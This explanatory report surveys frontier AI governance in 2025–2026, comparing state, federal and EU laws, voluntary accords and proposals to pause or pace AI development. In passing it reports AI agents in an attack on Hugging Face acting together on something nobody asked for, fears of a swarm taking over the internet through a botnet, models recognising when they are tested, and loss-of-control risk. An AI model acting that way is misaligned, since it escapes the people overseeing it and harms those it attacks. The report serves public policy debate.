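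A law can require companies to follow their own frameworks without requiring them to meet a safety standard. Suppose one company promises to have outside hackers attack every new model for four weeks before release, while a rival promises only to consider outside testing. The first company releases its model after three weeks of attacks. The rival considers testing, decides against it, and releases its model too. Only the first company has broken the law, although its model had far more testing. Under a safety standard, an official or auditor would judge whether each model was safe enough, whatever its maker had promised.

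A law like California's SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI's researchers had already found phrases such as "may consider" in most frameworks before the law came into force. A company may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and it can keep stricter promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

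The law makes it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own wording. OpenAI called its rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex ambiguous, and before 2026 the argument would have ended there. Now California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53 according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), could ask a court to decide what the rule meant. But a court would probably rule long after the release, and the fine is small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and most frontier developers are much larger.

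New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law does not include the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, records other provisions that legislators in both states dropped. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and they also removed whistleblower protection. California's legislators added an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

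Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature approved in 2026, kept the requirement for outside audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the bill's main distinguishing feature. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This was the bill's most controversial part, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined revives it.

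### What the European Union adds

The EU's rules apply to more models and more kinds of harm. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Using Epoch AI's public estimates, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the European one. Those estimates probably miss some models, since developers don't always disclose their compute.

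The rules also cover different harms. Under the American state laws, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies' duties in Europe also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and a single death makes an incident serious. Under the Code, a company has ten days to report a death and two to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

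The Act sets out broad duties, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but those that don't must show another way that they comply with the Act. A company that signs must define how much systemic risk it will accept and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. This is stricter than California's rule because the framework must include a stopping point, but the company still chooses that point.

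The Code also requires outside evaluation unless a company can't find suitable experts or its model is similar enough to one already considered safe. The second exception could save a lot of pointless testing of minor updates, but it could also let risk increase gradually if each model needs to resemble only the one before.

European officials have much stronger powers to act on a breach than American officials do. The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. A company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. That power would do little about copies of the weights that thieves or the company had already distributed. A research prototype like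 the one in July's attack on Hugging Face could also fall outside the Act if its maker never meant to put it on the market.

### Promises to governments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, relies on companies to check themselves. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses those controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone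 involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The accord had no deadlines until early December. The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

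These dates are in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Those standards are also internal, so auditors at OpenAI and Meta could apply quite different ones and both report that the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that required them.

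The accord could still make a real difference at Google and Meta, which have now promised the outside audits that their frameworks lack. It also covers training, while SB 53 requires nothing before training starts. Microsoft and Amazon have their own frameworks but have not signed the accord.

An executive order that Trump signed in June created a second voluntary US arrangement, under which companies can give the government access to a model before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day review and the signed order cut this to 30 days after industry pushback. Outsiders had trouble finding out what officials were looking for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing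 frontier models, partly so that Congress could use it to write a law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is wider but looser. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

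### A federal standard of safety

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and a company could then no longer meet its legal duty with an almost empty document.

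Its other duties depend on a company's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it had done so. It would also normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

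The bill defines "good enough" by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 2 percent chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse a 2 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, especially if the benefits went to others. The verifier would also need an estimate of that chance, which companies' own risk reports still mostly describe in words.

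The bill would hold companies to its public standard only indirectly, although Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, praises it for holding both companies and verifiers to that standard. The Attorney General could sue a company that failed to hire a verifier, refused it access or ignored its report, but the bill lists no penalty for failing to meet the standard itself. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring companies to fix inadequate safeguards. Without such rules, a company could publish an unfavourable report, with redactions, and leave the safeguards as they were.

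The exception is imminent danger, in which case the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use at once, for up to 45 days. A final order could follow for 90 days at a time, and each renewal would require a new finding of danger. A company could ask the department for a quick hearing, but it could not go to court before a final order unless it had a constitutional objection.

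Verifiers would have mixed incentives to be strict. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the department could revoke their licences if the models they approved proved unsafe. But the companies they assess would hire them, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. The risk of losing a licence would then have to be their main incentive to be strict, and it depends on someone discovering the verifier's mistake, ideally before it leads to a disaster.

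### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over state laws

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies". The bill would also require outside evaluations, and it uses the same figures for catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). But evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

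The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not stopping the model.

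FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft make opposite mistakes more likely. An overcautious or vindictive Secretary could use FRONTIER to halt a harmless model for weeks before any court reviewed the order. Under the draft, a dangerous model could keep running while the case was in court. Anthropic has some reason to fear the first mistake, since CSIS reports that in June the federal government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But FRONTIER could guard against abuse by letting a court review the first order within days, while still allowing the government to act before winning a case.

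Both texts would override (preempt) state laws on frontier AI. FRONTIER would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass some laws, such as those protecting children, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. Hashim thinks the ban covers the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" makes it arguable whether laws already in force are included. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is today.

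The argument for one national law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts each required a different report, companies would do more paperwork without making the model any safer. CSIS sees the state laws as useful experiments that a national law could build on. Overriding state laws is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong and can change as models do. FRONTIER's regulators would have to review their requirements for frameworks every year. Under Anthropic's draft, the department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

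As written, FRONTIER would limit state law as soon as it passed, but companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The department could take 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first licence to hire one. They could therefore go about 18 months without a verifier, even if the first licence came the day the rules were ready. At METR's November rate, time horizons would grow about thirtyfold in that time. Keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin would close this gap.

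Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will rewrite it. Cimino also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wants, including newer ideas about pacing that the company had not yet worked out how to put into law. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what the company is asking for. That seems right, because a leading developer's first draft may become the starting point for a compromise.

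### Should disclosure come first?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a first step: companies disclose what they do, and legislators use the evidence to write better rules later, without freezing the technology. This argument has some merit, because nobody could have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework if the framework had been secret.

Tests also go out of date too quickly to write into law. A statute that named AISI's Zero Energy range would already need amending. But a legislature can require a level of safety without naming a test. FRONTIER, for example, would have verifiers propose their own methods and explain how they will keep those methods current.

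Disclosure also produces evidence slowly. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California must begin issuing yearly reports on safety incidents by January 1, 2027, a year after companies' duties began. The reports will be anonymised, so readers may not be able to tell which company's safeguards failed.

Critics say that disclosure laws mostly give legal force to documents the companies had already written. CSIS's history supports them, finding that the strictest state bills failed while those closest to industry practice became law. It describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator. Because SaferAI rated most of the companies' documents poorly, making companies follow them is a limited gain.

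The main objection to stricter rules is that they favour big companies. If outside assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a company earning $5 billion and 40 percent from one earning $50 million. Industry critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in FRONTIER's June draft. The version introduced in July largely avoids this problem by requiring six-monthly assessments only for the largest developers. Smaller developers would need a yearly compliance audit only after spending $1 billion on AI, and a company that can raise that much can probably afford the audit.

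Exempting smaller companies can also leave dangerous models outside the rules. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model as subject to the strictest rules. California's legislators considered giving their attorney general a weaker version of this power but dropped the idea. FRONTIER would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods could train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute.

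## What do people mean by a pause, and who wants one?

No American law in force can stop a frontier model, so the pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and they differed in scope. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept selling its existing models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and separately delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

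A proposal for a pause has to specify what would stop, who would stop it, what would trigger the stop and what would end it. A pause could stop training, release, internal use, or AI-assisted research, in which a company uses its models to build better ones. A ban on release, for example, would not have affected the research prototype that took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it.

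### Stopping for a fixed time or after a failed test

The best-known proposal is still *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Companies could have kept selling products and training smaller models. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

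More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no leading developer stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Anthropic put the first safety framework into effect the week the six months would have ended. Each company then wrote its own rules, and in most cases nobody outside the company had to audit them.

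Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers would not have known what to do with the time, because that year's models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about research on misaligned models, but a weaker one about the shared rules the letter asked for, because deciding who audits whom doesn't require a more capable model. Congress is still debating that question.

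Another 2023 proposal, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, ties the pause to a test result instead of a date. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities would stop training it, hold back its release and warn the other developers, who would then stop training and releasing similar models. They would all restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Work would resume once the developers had analysed the ability and put adequate protections in place. The proposal also rules out publishing a frontier model's weights, because developers could then no longer restrict access to it.

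Had developers adopted this scheme, OpenAI's warning in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities could have stopped work at Anthropic and Google too, depending on which of their models counted as similar to Astra. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute, but don't settle on a measure. They also don't say how dangerous a model must be to fail. A low threshold would stop the whole industry often, but raising it could let through a model that should have failed.

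Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would hold developers to the scheme:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Several developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

Agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, which the two researchers treat as a major obstacle. The Seoul commitments of 2024 don't require a company to stop because of a danger in a rival's model. The FRONTIER bill comes closest to the legal version of a pause, but it would allow emergency orders only when a catastrophe is imminent, and a failed test might not show that.

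The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would have no fixed time limit. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Companies could keep training models that fall short of superintelligence, but the statement doesn't say how they would recognise that threshold before crossing it.

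Senator Bernie Sanders made a blunter demand in August 2026, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause AI development. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders argued that their models had reached the danger levels at which the companies had promised to stop. One of the promises he quoted was Anthropic's from 2023, which the company had withdrawn six months before the letter. He didn't say what would end the pause.

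### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,171 signatories. Their only request is that the US government back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down or stop now, and they named no date, threshold or speed. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist yet.

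Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement is not a call to stop, though the article's headline has the signatories asking for "a way to slow AI down". Sanders told the companies that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". Both descriptions are fair only if readers remember that the signatories asked for someone to develop a way to slow or pause AI, and did not say when it should be used.

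Signatories want different things. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. He also quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who thinks there is roughly a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction and wants slower development with much more outside auditing. The 1,171 signatures are good evidence that many people in the industry want the option to slow down, but they don't show how many would use it today.

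### Amodei's case for pacing

By September, Amodei had come to believe that the industry should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on something nobody had asked them to do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

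In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators from outside the company continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

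He turned this into five principles for legislation in November:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company has to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model can't help to improve later ones during a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
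5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

These principles are much tougher than the draft bill Anthropic had been showing to Congress a few weeks before, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

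Still, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, mostly for why a pause would be undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. On feasibility, the September essay cites the legal problems with agreements between companies and the difficulty of checking what other countries do.

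Amodei's position is closer to a pause than it sounds. The second and fifth principles would let an agency stop a company from training a model, with no fixed end date. Parekh (2026) describes the two together in *AI: Pacing 2.0* as something close to a licence to train. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reached the same threshold with poor safeguards, all three would have to stop, which would look a lot like a coordinated pause with the force of law. But Amodei rejects a general halt that applies however good a company's safeguards are.

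OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would raise those limits only as developers prove their safeguards work. Parekh notes that they propose no government role, waiting period or enforcement, so companies would have to trust one another to keep to the limits.

Supporters of pacing also disagree about how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI development might resume in a worse position after a pause, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means either. He distinguishes limits on what companies put into AI development, safety standards they must meet before continuing, and caps on how much progress they may make at a time. Amodei's thresholds are safety standards, and his waiting period is a kind of cap on progress.

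Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to cap the share of its compute that a company can spend on making models more capable at 15 percent, with an independent auditor checking. The company in their example starts at 64 percent, so it would have to move more than three quarters of that compute to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. Auditors can count compute more easily than they can judge safety, and a government would find it hard to use a uniform cap against a company it dislikes. But Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A compute cap would allow careful and careless companies the same share.

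### The case for stopping now

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the pause would gain time and show China that the US was serious, and that American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume research and development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

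The group's position seems to have hardened. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that some team members thought beginning aggressive pacing at once would clearly be good, while others expected it to be neutral or weakly good. It also describes how a quick pause could work. The government would require companies to use all their compute to answer customers' requests, which would preserve their income from existing models but leave no compute for training new ones. Companies could still stockpile training data, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

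Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks slowing AI development is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 would not avert the danger and that "You need to stop the car!" When Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment in November, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison than slowing to 50. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, six such waits would add only 84 days.

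In Häggström's comparison, a slower driver in fog goes over the same cliff a little later. This is convincing only to someone who already doubts that developers would learn enough by slowing down. If driving slowly also lets the driver see further, a lower speed could be enough. Amodei expects something like this, because developers with more time could study each model before building the next.

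Häggström also wants companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. This position is usually called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument by attacking it, though he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Alexander also wants to keep a fallback in which those companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is in practice what ordinary advocates of an AI race want, since both expect the good side to win the race.

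*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a more limited version, in which one company stops its frontier training and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to safety and products, and resume training if other companies didn't follow. This answers the worry that a careful company would give up its place for good. However, rivals who knew the pause was conditional might wait for it to end. Irving himself argues that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and the company would need such evidence to decide when to resume.

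### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | None; immediate | After at least six months |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Training and release of the dangerous model and similar ones; access to similar models; related publications | The developer that finds the danger, then the others | A failed test for dangerous abilities | Adequate protections |
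| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | None; immediate | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanders's letter, August 2026 | AI development | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Danger levels that Sanders considers already reached | Not stated |
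| Irving, November 2026 | Frontier training, perhaps all capabilities research | One company | That company's decision | Training resumes if others don't follow |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | Capabilities research above 15% of compute | AI companies | A start date | A more durable policy |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Frontier companies | The end of training for a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
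| Amodei's thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deployment of a particular model | The company building it | A capability threshold without matching safeguards | Matching safeguards |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | US companies first | None; as soon as possible | An international deal, or failed talks with China |
| Häggström, December 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Each company, whatever its rivals do | None; immediate | Not stated |

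### Disagreements about facts and about risk

The largest factual disagreement is about how hard it is to align AI systems with their developers' intentions. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. Lifland says that getting the risk very low would take many years, and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Research could in principle narrow this disagreement, but the evidence is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested.

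Amodei and the AI Futures Project give similar estimates of the American lead over China. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months in August, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. On either estimate, the lead might cover one extra year but not two. Amodei's plan therefore needs tighter export controls to lengthen the lead, Chinese cooperation, or an alignment problem that can be solved quickly. Lifland's timeline of many years would almost certainly require China to slow down as well.

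People disagree about how AI will progress even before they get to these questions. Buterin describes one group that expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution without replacing everything people do, and another that thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. The first group is likely to see a pause as withholding a useful technology from people who need it.

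Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. As an example of a legal limit, the AI Futures Project suggested letting each frontier company run roughly a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month if China did not cooperate. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. The group calls this limit enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It could still accept such a limit as a last resort, because it put the risk of an unrestricted race at 75 percent in the same example. Häggström holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally, so no estimate of what rivals would do could persuade him to accept 42 percent.

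People also disagree about how much weight to give the harms of waiting. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. To him, a long delay would harm people too. Two people who agreed on the probability of disaster could still disagree about how many lives earlier cures would have to save to justify the risk.

They could also disagree about who should make that choice. The Statement on Superintelligence would require strong public support, as well as scientific consensus, to lift the ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slower pace.

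## What would be assessed during a pause, and what would allow work to resume?

A pause does not make any model safer by itself. Leicht's worry that development might resume in a worse position is one form of the common objection that extra time is useless without a plan for using it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities: building more capable AI safely, judging how risky a given step is, and holding back. A pause uses only the third, and is worth having if people spend the time improving the first two.

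Some of that work could start now and needs only more time than companies currently leave between models. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range, and METR published its disagreement with Anthropic nearly four months after the date it concerned. Other work might not finish however long a pause lasts, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model behaves well when it can often tell that someone is testing it.

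Larsen and Dean think their compute cap would probably not gain enough time to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up a more durable policy. The AI Futures Project likewise sees a full pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

### What Anthropic stopped in November

Anthropic's recent delay is an example of a company planning such a pause alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and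 improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

The same essay described three other measures, which some news reports conflated with the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's account of two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The third measure is a 14-day waiting period after training, during which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

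| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation | Smaller-scale research; sales of current models | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | When Anthropic's misuse filters are good enough |
| Limited internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | Restricted use and testing | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
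| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Other uses | 14 days after training |

Amodei writes in a footnote that the smaller-scale research should let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That weakens the delay, which Lifland's group estimates will hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

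The movement of staff may matter more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others are now following, including several senior leaders of capabilities work. A company that restarts training in January with fewer people on it will probably go more slowly than before.

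It is harder to know what Anthropic has achieved with the time. Constantin reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, readers can't tell whether its model weights are now safe from attackers such as a foreign intelligence service.

The 14-day wait is too short for much outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to publish their comments on a risk report. Even if they received the report on the day training ended, the new model could help build its successor for more than two weeks before their comments were due. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, and recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait applies to a model that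 "advances the frontier", so someone at Anthropic also has to decide which models qualify.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment. It gives outsiders no score or security level to check, and nobody outside the company has to agree before training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving its compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on that. A published restart condition would let people judge whether the company was right to start in January, though it would not show what Anthropic had really planned for November.

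### How an assessment would go

Suppose Anthropic had instead agreed to let an outside assessment decide whether pretraining could begin. The assessors would first need a written scope listing the models, activities and risks they would examine and the results that would count as failure. They should agree on this before seeing any results, because otherwise a company that fails a test can argue that the test was unimportant.

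In this case the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. Assessors could examine Claude Mythos 5.2 and other current models, which will probably help build the next one, and forecast how much more capable their successor will be. They could also examine the company. Approval to begin pretraining shouldn't count as approval to use the finished model internally or to release it, because each of those decisions needs evidence that only the new model can provide.

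The scope also has to include whether the company is ready to resume work. OpenAI limited the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face to events over about two and a half weeks, and the inquiry's terms left out whether the company had followed its framework. The investigators learned a lot about how the agents behaved, but their report couldn't have shown whether OpenAI was ready to resume training.

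Next, assessors need access to staff, records and models. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with employee-like access, according to Johnson, so it would not have to spend the first weeks of a pause negotiating access.

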